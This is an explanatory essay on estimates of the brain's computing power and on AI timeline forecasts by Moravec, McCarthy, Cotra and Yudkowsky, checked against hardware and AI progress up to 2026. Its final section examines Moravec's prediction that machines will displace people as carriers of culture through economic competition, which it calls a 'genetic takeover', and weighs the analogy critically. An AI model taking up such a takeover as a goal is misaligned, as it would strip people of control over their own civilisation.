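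An estimate in Sandberg shows why arguing from erased bits instead is risky. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike erases about one bit. At one spike a second, 10^11 neurons would erase 10^11 bits a second. If those were the only bits the brain erased, Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s would amount to 10,000 FLOP per erased bit, whereas Kaplan's intuition is that the figure should be about one. The model may miss most of the erasures, but a low count of erased bits doesn't guarantee a low requirement for computing.

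Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If he is right, matching the brain doesn't require simulating its metabolism or protein complexes, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take at least 10^25 FLOP/s. Kaplan thinks the limit is useful for answering the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes, but he also thinks the true figure is many orders of magnitude lower. He compares the limit to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

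### How much of the energy goes to computing

Using all 20 watts in this calculation assumes that the whole supply could go to computing. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, broke down the cortex's energy use by function and found that very little goes to computing. A preprint of their work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put the ratio of communication to computation at just over 20.

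The ratio depends on what counts as computation. For Levy and Calvert, a neuron computes when it combines its inputs to determine when it fires, which takes around 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions. *Brain power*, a commentary on the audit, notes that their framework treats the energy-intensive processes that supply and operate synaptic terminals as communication. Someone who thinks computation happens at the synapse would get a much less lopsided ratio.

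Estimates that count synaptic events treat every arriving signal as a piece of computation. By Levy and Calvert's accounting, most of the energy used for a signal goes to delivering it. But a program that uses the same 2,000 inputs still has to add them all up, however little energy the neuron spends on the addition, so the accounting doesn't lower the counts by a factor of 35 or any other factor.

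Counting only the tenth of a watt that the cortex uses for computing could lower the limit from Landauer's principle to about 3 × 10^19 bit erasures a second. This figure leaves out the rest of the brain and assumes that none of the cortex's communication does any computing.

In computer chips, moving information takes even more energy relative to computing than it does in the brain. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. If moving information uses most of the energy in both brains and computers, comparing them by how much information they move may make more sense than comparing them by how much arithmetic they do.

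### Traversed edges per second

The research group AI Impacts made this comparison with a benchmark for supercomputers. The computer searches a large random network of points joined by links, or "edges", working outwards from one point until it has followed every edge. Its score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), mostly reflects how quickly it can move data.

A brain can't run the benchmark, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as points, synapses as edges and each signal through a synapse as one traversal. The calculation is

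1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second ≈ 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS.

The top computer in the November 2014 rankings, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just above the bottom of this range.

AI Impacts lists several ways the comparison could fail. The comparison leaves out communication inside neurons, and a spike might carry more information than one traversal because its timing can matter. The networks also differ in structure, with an average of 32 links per point in the benchmark and several thousand per neuron in the brain. However, the benchmark's random links should be unusually hard to follow, and a brain with more local connections would be easier to imitate.

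AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts TEPS into FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers. The median was 1.9 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per edge traversed. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it did not investigate whether the brain's ratio is similar.

The conversion from TEPS to FLOP is the weakest part of the estimate. The number of TEPS is already a count of synaptic events, so the conversion allows 530 FLOP per event, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 530 comes from how engineers build supercomputers and has nothing to do with synapses. People who promoted the benchmark complained that these machines had far more arithmetic speed than many problems could use. If so, the ratio would overstate the computing needed for the brain's communication. Christiano adds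 that the ratio of computing to communication has changed over time. Traditional processors do less computing per unit of communication than graphics chips, and their ratios would give very low estimates for the brain.

### Comparing the brain with one graphics chip

In his own estimate, Christiano compares the brain with a single V100. He starts with the information in a spike. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike could arrive at any of about 1,000 moments, so it carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Precision to the nearest microsecond would only double this.

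Christiano uses estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring to estimate that about 10^9 bytes a second are communicated across the brain and 10^11 among nearby neurons. The V100 can move 3 × 10^11 bytes a second on and off the chip and 10^12 to and from its memory, which are about 300 and 10 times the brain's respective figures. Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so on this evidence alone the brain would perform about that or less.

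But we know other things about them, and Carlsmith shows how the answer changes when the comparison includes memory. Storing the brain's synaptic weights would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The rule of thumb therefore gives answers more than a thousand times apart, depending on which resource is compared.

The bandwidth figures also leave out the shortest distances, where Christiano says the brain communicates more. A synapse stores its weight where the signal arrives, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch the weight from memory. If a program fetched one byte for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that reach synapses every second, it would need 10 to 1,000 times the V100's memory bandwidth. A chip that can carry much more long-distance traffic than the brain can therefore still be too slow to run a program that represents every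 synapse.

Christiano suggests that a machine might make up for less computing with better communication, since extra computing helps less when a system can't move the results around. To calculate how much computing better communication could replace, we would need a formula for how performance depends on both, and nobody has one for the brain.

### From ceilings to requirements

Energy figures can also mislead in the opposite direction. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, against about 10 watts for the brain, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg replied that at 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for computers then in use, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Most estimates for the brain are lower, and using one of them would reduce the power needed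 in proportion. Krauss's figure depended on how much computing he thought a mind needs, which he couldn't infer from the brain's energy use.

At best, the brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. It doesn't give a minimum, because a machine may do the same job in a different way. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. The person is slow because conscious thought handles each item indirectly, using a great many neurons to represent something a computer can store in a few bytes. Sandberg argues that nobody can say how much of the brain's energy use a machine would have to match until someone understands which activity the brain's abilities depend on.

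## Dated forecasts, the software objection and the record of machines

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast computing gets cheaper and how cheap a computer as powerful as the brain must be before anyone will use it for AI. Moravec made this calculation several times between 1976 and 2008. Most of the computing speed he predicted has arrived, some of it early, but the robots he expected to come with it have not.

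### Moravec's dates

In 1976 Moravec thought that a million PDP-10s, or about 10^12 instructions a second, would match a brain. He plotted prices since 1950 and found that the cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall over the next five years, after which the rate would return to tenfold every five years. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in parts, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them immediately and the equivalent of a million in ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still estimated ten years.

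His forecast was more than a decade too early. It required computing to cost a dollar per MIPS by 1986. His own later figures put the price at $1,000 in 1990, roughly $20 in 1997 and 11 cents in 2008, so it must have fallen to a dollar in the early 2000s. His starting price was probably too low, since $1,000 bought about as much computing in 1990 as he thought it did in 1976.

The early dates also assumed that somebody would pay for the project. Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, linking a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. When no such project appeared, he thought a supercomputer could reach the required speed in about 20 years if AI got as much effort as the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too, and in *Mind Children* he relied on falling prices alone. He expected that trend, if it continued,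 to bring 10^13 operations a second to a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and to a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He later remembered the second forecast as $10,000 by 2020 or 2030.

In 1998 Moravec raised his figure for the brain to 10^14 but kept roughly the same date, because computers had improved faster than he expected. He predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030, and estimated that humanlike machines would make economic sense at a price of about $1,000.

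Ten years later he was more cautious. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008; online 2009), he wrote that a personal computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS and had to become 10,000 times faster, which would take 20 or 30 years. That is about 13 doublings, so he was assuming that speed doubled every 18 to 27 months. In the late 1990s he had seen it double every year. At that pace, the 500 MIPS available to AI programs in 1998 would have grown to 500,000 by 2008, but the fastest desktop computers had only 50,000.

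| Forecast made | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Date forecast | When machines reached that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | Early 2000s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | About 2000 | By 1998 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| 1988, as recalled in 2004 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 | By 2020, in FLOP/s |
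| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About 2025, in FLOP/s and after inflation |
| 2008 | 10^14 | Personal computer | 2028 to 2038 | About 2025, in FLOP/s |

Moravec himself mentions the supercomputer that meets the third forecast. Virginia Tech built it in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about six million dollars, and measured its speed at more than 10^13 operations a second.

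### Prices in 2026

By 2020 a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the speed Moravec remembered forecasting for that price.

His 1998 forecast is harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though shops have often charged more. It is rated at a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, both the price and the date look right.

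But Moravec made his forecast in MIPS. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, executes 240,000 MIPS, about 400 times fewer than his 100 million. The card works on many numbers at once, which suits edge detection and neural networks, so FLOP/s seem a fair measure for the work Moravec had in mind. The card would be far slower on a program that branches often. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used an empirical relationship between the two units to convert Moravec's figure into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. By that conversion, the card has three times the speed it needs.

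The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than the 100 terabytes Moravec estimated for the brain. Even at $3 a gigabyte, 100 terabytes of working memory would cost $300,000. A cheap computer of 2026 therefore matches his estimate of the brain's speed but has far too little memory.

The dates also depend on Moravec's choice of $1,000 as the price of the computer. He asked in 1998 why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Grace thought he had set the price far too low. A computer that lasts three years and does the work of a person paid $50 an hour should be worth about a million dollars. A $1,000 computer doing useful work for only 40 hours a week would cost about 16 cents an hour over a few years. Raising the price a thousandfold makes the date a bit over a decade earlier.

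Grace calculated that enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour at 2015 prices. If that estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

When a journalist from *New York* magazine asked Moravec in 2026 about his 1988 prediction, he replied that things were more or less on track and wouldn't take much longer, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

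### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy replied to Moravec's 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file he saved seventeen days after the date on the essay. He doubted Moravec's conclusions for two reasons. He thought the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if they were programmed well enough.

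McCarthy also argued against Moravec using Moravec's own numbers. At 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations, a PDP-10 should fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer model, the KL-10, should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Both are far too slow for steering a robot but fast enough for a demonstration. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times as much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should be able to show it. McCarthy called the claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false".

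This is a good argument because it separates how fast a program runs from whether anyone knows how to write it. Nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program with human-level vision, even one that took nine hours to run.

Moravec gave a partial answer in his essay by comparing AI with flight, which birds had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Designers made little progress while their engines were too weak, but once they had aeroplanes that flew badly, they quickly learned to build better ones. More computing power would likewise let AI researchers test competing methods. A nine-hour run is enough to demonstrate a finished program, but a researcher who needs a thousand such runs to find that program would wait a year.

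McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power Moravec wanted, but he denied that the increase would be enough or that it was strictly necessary.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec gave a fuller reply in 1998, when he argued that AI improves at the rate its researchers' computers do. Critics pointed to decades of disappointing results as evidence that something other than hardware was missing. Moravec replied that the computers available to AI researchers had hardly improved in that time. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

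Moravec traced a fall in the price of researchers' machines from $10 million in the 1960s to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 for minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 for workstations later in that decade. Speed barely rose over this period because each time computing became ten times cheaper, researchers had about a tenth as much to spend on each machine. Once prices could hardly fall further, speed began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

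He matched these speeds with what robots could see. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, and at 10 MIPS it could track complex grey patches. At 100 MIPS it could follow roads, and at 1,000 MIPS it could build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the robot's surroundings. Reading machines also improved with speed, from relying on hand-coded feature detectors at around 10 MIPS to learning unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

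He took another example from mathematics. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

This supports the view that a lack of speed was holding AI back, but it doesn't show that speed was enough, since programmers were also learning during those years. Machines that had the speed but still lacked the abilities are better evidence on that question. Moravec (2011), in *Watson and the future of AI*, discussed IBM's question-answering machine, which had 90 servers, 15 terabytes of memory and a speed of 80 teraflops (8 × 10^13 FLOP/s), close to his figure for the whole brain. Watson went on to beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could do little else a person can do. McCarthy's doubt about existing ideas looks sound, at least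 for the ideas in Watson.

### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec had one check on his brain figure that didn't involve the retina. Deep Blue played chess about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the 100 million he estimated for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would mean the two players were using about the same amount of computing.

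Nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency at chess. Moravec got one-thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his estimate for the brain, then judged the result plausible. If the brain's figure were 10^13 instructions a second, Kasparov's efficiency would be about a third. Carlsmith's 10^15 would make it about one three-hundredth, treating an instruction as a FLOP. None of these efficiencies is obviously absurd, so the check doesn't show which brain estimate is right.

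Deep Blue's rating of 3 million MIPS doesn't rule out lower estimates for the brain, including Moravec's own figure from 1976. Kasparov's brain must have at least the computing power that champion-level chess requires, but that is far less than 3 million MIPS. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, with results worthy of a world-class player. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. If it used the same 16,000 instructions per position, it ran at about 320 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rating.

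Moravec's check therefore ended up supporting McCarthy. In twelve years, better software cut the computing needed for excellent chess by a factor of thousands. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was enough to beat Kasparov, but it is weak evidence of how much computing chess requires and even weaker evidence of what Kasparov's brain can do.

### Running a mind and producing one

Moravec's dates are for running a mind and leave out the computation needed to train one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at a well-known AI forecast. A computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 30 years to do that much arithmetic.

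Training GPT-3 would take 12 days on the factory computers Moravec had in mind, which were a thousand times as powerful. Allowing for such computers was sensible, but it doesn't fit well with his argument about price. Copying a trained program spreads its cost over all the copies, so spending twenty million dollars or more on the computer that trains it no longer looks foolish. AI companies eventually spent that much and far more.

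In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list drafted with the help of language models, the essayist Gwern (2026) asks whether Moravec would still scale up from the retina or would now start from training compute, data or algorithmic efficiency. Gwern also asks what Moravec's forecasts underweighted most, and lists willingness to spend as one option. That seems the best answer on the hardware side, because Moravec based his dates on when computers as powerful as the brain would become household goods, while the companies that made AI work bought buildings full of them.

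### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of her forecast in 2020. She began with estimates of the brain's computing, which suggest how fast a finished model would have to run. She then estimated how many examples it would need to learn from and how long each would last. An example might last a second if the model finds out at once whether it has done well, or months if it has to carry out a long plan first. The calculation is

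training compute = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples.

In an example with made-up round numbers, a model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from 10^12 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^27 FLOP. If each lasts a day, or about 10^5 seconds, it takes about 10^32 FLOP. The same estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore lead to estimates of training compute that differ by a factor of 100,000.

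Cotra did this for several lengths of example and added other starting points. One was the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, more than 10^40 FLOP. She weighted each estimate, then projected how quickly companies would spend more on training, chips would get cheaper and better methods would reduce the computing needed. The result was a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports.

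Today, most forecasters who expect current methods to work give earlier dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, and her main error was underestimating how fast methods would improve. She assumed that training would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but later data indicate a gain of about 200 per cent. Combined with growth in computing, this gain multiplies the effective power of training by 10.7 each year, rather than by the 3.6 that she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected.

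The retrospective puts the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in about 22 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12, in 2032. The more detailed models gave similar dates. Davidson's had a median of 2043, which became 2030 when another analyst, John Crox, ran it with the newer growth rates.

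Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 per cent a year. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that matching one old classifier is a narrow, well-defined goal that researchers could work towards directly. Later research found instead that matching an old classifier is an easy task with few improvements left to make, and that progress is faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

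The correction moves Cotra's date close to what other forecasters now expect, but they may be wrong too, so the agreement doesn't show that the method works. The correction also shows that the dispute over the brain's computing power contributed little to the error. In this model, a tenfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by about two years at the slower growth rate and by one year at the faster one.

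### Yudkowsky's attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Much of it is a dialogue, and in a part set in 1988 he argues with an imaginary Moravec.

He says the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how fast their knowledge of intelligence and algorithms improves, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could read the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Even with a good graph, not knowing either one of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

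Yudkowsky is confident that people who understood intelligence well could build a mind that uses less computing than the brain. A neuron can perform only a couple of hundred steps a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast serial processor can do parallel work in sequence, but slow parallel parts can't always reproduce fast serial work. Neurons are also noisy, and it takes less computing to imitate noisy parts with precise ones than the reverse. If he is right, the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because the computing needed falls as people understand intelligence better.

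The dialogue is unfair to Moravec about the date. The imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for 2010, when a supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second. The real Moravec forecast the supercomputer for 2010 and a personal computer with the same power for 2030, and he doubted that anyone would use the supercomputer for AI. Yudkowsky adds that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but Moravec was describing several that had passed it in 2004.

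Defenders of Cotra's forecast replied that it was useful as a soft upper limit. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would work by a certain date, a better idea could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky agreed that a better idea would probably come first. He thought this made Cotra's date too late, and that anyone who knew this shouldn't have centred the forecast there.

Astral Codex Ten finds that by 2026 no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. The largest break from those trends came around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computing power while they answer. But Yudkowsky had also said that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods succeeded sooner or because someone found new ones. Forecasters have moved towards his view of the date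 because of faster progress with existing methods.

Among the critics, a blogger called Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the actual error. He argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep improving, but he also pointed out how little work had gone into the figure for algorithmic progress.

### A language model from 2026

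Modern AI makes it possible to compare Moravec's figure with a machine that can do many kinds of mental work. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, which means that the company behind it has published the numbers it learned in training, called parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it uses 49 billion parameters, and each of these takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

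49 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token.

At 50 to 100 tokens a second, the model runs at 5 × 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s. This is a twentieth to a tenth of Moravec's 1998 figure, and the top of the range equals his 1988 figure. At the speed of human speech, about four tokens a second, the model would need about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

At most, the model shows that some tasks educated people find demanding need less computing power than Moravec's figure. It doesn't show that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. The model can't do everything a person can, so it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition. It also doesn't have to process a continuous stream of sights and sounds while controlling a body, which takes up much of the brain.

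The speed also doesn't show how much computing one answer takes. Many models write out long reasoning before they reply. Reasoning of 10,000 tokens takes 10^15 FLOP, as much as the brain would do in ten seconds by Moravec's estimate. The simple formula also leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. If each parameter takes up one byte, the computer has to read 49 gigabytes to produce a single token, or 2,500 to 4,900 gigabytes a second at these speeds. The graphics card that meets Moravec's speed forecast can't store that many parameters. Companies answer many users at once so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them.

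By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in the training text. If a model of this size learned from 20 trillion tokens, which is an assumption and not Mistral's figure, training would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 1,900 years to do this.

The same model gives a rough test of McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1976 were fast enough. A PDP-10 would need at least 10^5 seconds, or 28 hours, to produce one token. Its memory held a little over a megabyte, and the programs that work today are far too big for that. Someone might still find a completely different program that fits, so this doesn't refute McCarthy's claim, but in fifty years nobody has come close to finding one.

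### Software and robots in 2026

Computers have long been good at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things people find easy, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in Scientific American that the ability to recognise things and find a way around had hundreds of millions of years to improve because survival depended on it, while skill at calculation was irrelevant. Recognising a cup feels easy because so much of the brain is built for such tasks. People use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes a calculation that a few hundred neurons could do in milliseconds if they were wired for it.

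In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were the lowlands, already under water, and chess and theorem proving were the foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century.

Machines have improved quickly at tasks involving symbols and language. Gwern's list assumes that language models write, program and reason well, and can pass exams. The research group METR measures progress in software and similar work by how long a task would take a person. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of METR's findings, AI systems have moved from tasks that take people seconds to ones that take hours.

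Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest abilities for machines, but they learned to hold a conversation long before they learned to tidy a room. He also expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people would program for particular functions. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), he admitted in the 2026 interview that he had been wrong about this, and that he hadn't expected neural networks to so quickly pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

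Moravec's dates for robots have held up worse than his dates for computers. In 1991 he expected computer power to grow a thousandfold within a decade and make reptile-like robots possible. The increase came roughly on time, but in 2008 he was still predicting robots with the abilities of a lizard, now for 2010. These human-sized robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought they needed 20,000 MIPS, which the fastest desktop computers of 2008 already exceeded. He gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual abilities, the same year as in a 1995 *Wired* headline that the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves.

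Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots in 2026 can do backflips, dance in step and run a half marathon faster than a person. Moravec placed locomotion among the human abilities that machines would take longest to match, and they have now matched at least part of it. But Goldberg says that robots are nowhere near human dexterity. At a conference he attended in China, thousands of robotics engineers watched a debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no before the debate, and even more voted no afterwards.

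Robots are further behind in housework and care. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people in and out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet before 2028. In January 2026 he wrote that no general-purpose solution was in sight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars, AI chatbots* (2026). Brooks is a habitual sceptic, but more hopeful people also put such machines in the future. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) set a scene in 2036 in which general-purpose robots make beds and carry coffee around a care home.

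Reliability is one reason for the delay. When Moravec tried to sell robots, he found that factories wanted a machine to run for at least six months without trouble. They rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. A robot that sometimes drops a patient is useless, whereas a language model that sometimes gives a bad answer can still be useful, because a person can ignore the answer or ask again.

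The successes in language and software favor Moravec's side of the argument about computing power, because systems with general abilities appeared only after researchers had vastly more of it than in 1976. But McCarthy was right that more power wouldn't be enough by itself, since these systems also depend on training methods and network designs that nobody had then. The growth rates in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast suggest that computing power and better methods contributed about equally. In a typical recent year, companies trained their largest models with 3.6 times as much computing as the year before, and better methods made that computing 3 times as effective. Some of the gain from better methods may also support Moravec's view, because researchers find such methods by running experiments, as he said they would.

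The performance of robots fits McCarthy's side better. Moravec wrote in 2008 that if he was wrong about computing power, people would someday find skills that robots couldn't master even with computers powerful enough to match a whole brain. Dexterity is now a candidate, because computers with 10^14 FLOP/s are cheap and robots still can't use their hands nearly as well as people do. It is too early to call this a refutation, since that much computing has been cheap for only a short time and robots may still become as dexterous as people.

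Another possible explanation is that robots lack training data more than they lack computing speed or some undiscovered principle. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do while they fold a shirt or lift a patient.

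## The prediction that machines will take over human culture

Moravec thought that if engineers solved the problem of robot hands and machines could do any work that people do, people would lose their place as the main bearers of civilisation. He thought ordinary economic competition would be enough to cause this, without a revolt, as one employer after another found that machines did better work for less money.

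Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, traces his book *Robot* back to his 1978 essay and to *Mind Children* (1988). All three contain much the same argument:

1. Human culture already evolves much faster than human genes.
2. Machines can store and copy culture, and will eventually be able to add to it and to maintain and build themselves.
3. Competition rewards the companies and countries that hand work over to machines.
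4. Machines will therefore end up maintaining and extending culture without people.

To reach his conclusion, Moravec also has to assume that nobody will control the competition everywhere and permanently, because competition can reward a practice for centuries without making it universal if governments ban it and enforce the ban. Most of the later disagreement is about whether such permanent, worldwide control is possible.

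### From fast culture to self-sufficient machines

Moravec used "culture" to mean everything people pass on other than through their genes, including skills, science and technology. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* he treated cultural and genetic evolution as essentially the same process. Both work by trying large numbers of possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines. Cultural evolution is orders of magnitude faster, partly because people can predict some results without trying them and can borrow ideas from anyone.

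In *Robot* he added that modern life has changed "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". People evolved to live in tribal villages, but schooling can now take up half a working lifetime. Few would dispute that culture changes faster than biology, but cultural evolution doesn't have to harm biological evolution. Farming, for example, was a cultural invention that greatly increased the number of people.

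The premise about machines requires them to use culture as well as store it, whereas a library only stores it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec set the threshold at machines that know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Today's machines are well short of this on the physical side, since robots that can't fold laundry reliably can't run the mines and factories needed to build more robots.

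He supported the premise about competition by arguing that machines as clever as people would be cheaper to make and keep, could work without tiring, and could design their own successors. He thought their advantage would be greatest in space, where people need air, pressure and shielding. He expected settlements with a higher proportion of machines to grow faster, and the human part to become a "parasitic drag". He wrote that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero in the long run.

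If machine settlements grow faster than human ones, people can become a negligible share of civilisation without losing anything they had. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement of machines doubles in size every five years and one that has to house people doubles every 25. After a century, the machine settlement has grown about a millionfold and the human one sixteenfold. If they started out equal, the machine settlement is now about 65,000 times larger, but the human settlement has sixteen times as many people as before and none of them need be any poorer. People would lose what they had only if machines also competed with them for the same land, energy or political power.

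In *Robot*, Moravec applied the argument to life on Earth. He wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that each technical step towards intelligent robots was likely to benefit the people who made, sold and used it, so they had a reason to take it even if nobody wanted the final outcome. He considered intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms, and expected them to displace people from essential roles.

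### The genetic takeover

Moravec called this change a genetic takeover, including in the title of a 1989 book chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. The phrase comes from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that clay crystals carried heredity before DNA did. In his theory, small carbon-based molecules gathered on the surfaces of the crystals and linked into larger ones. Eventually the larger molecules could reproduce on their own, and life continued without the clay.

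In Moravec's version, people have the role of the clay. Genes built human brains, brains produced culture, and culture is now producing machines that may one day carry it on by themselves. He wrote in *Mind Children* that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" when that happens.

The analogy shows that a new carrier of heredity can depend completely on an old one and later do without it, and that this can happen gradually and without hostility. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes a more general claim by Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture. He thought that whenever a new kind of thing becomes able to copy itself, it will tend to take over and start a new kind of evolution.

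The analogy is poor evidence for the prediction, though. Nobody knows whether clay ever carried heredity, so the precedent may never have happened. Even if it did, a line of cells that switched from one genetic material to another would have gone on living, whereas Moravec expected machines to replace the organism as well as its genetic material. Tyler, who shares Moravec's expectations, treats this in *Memetic Takeover* as an additional "phenotypic takeover", a replacement of the bodies that the inherited information builds. Unlike clay, people can also foresee a takeover and do something about it.

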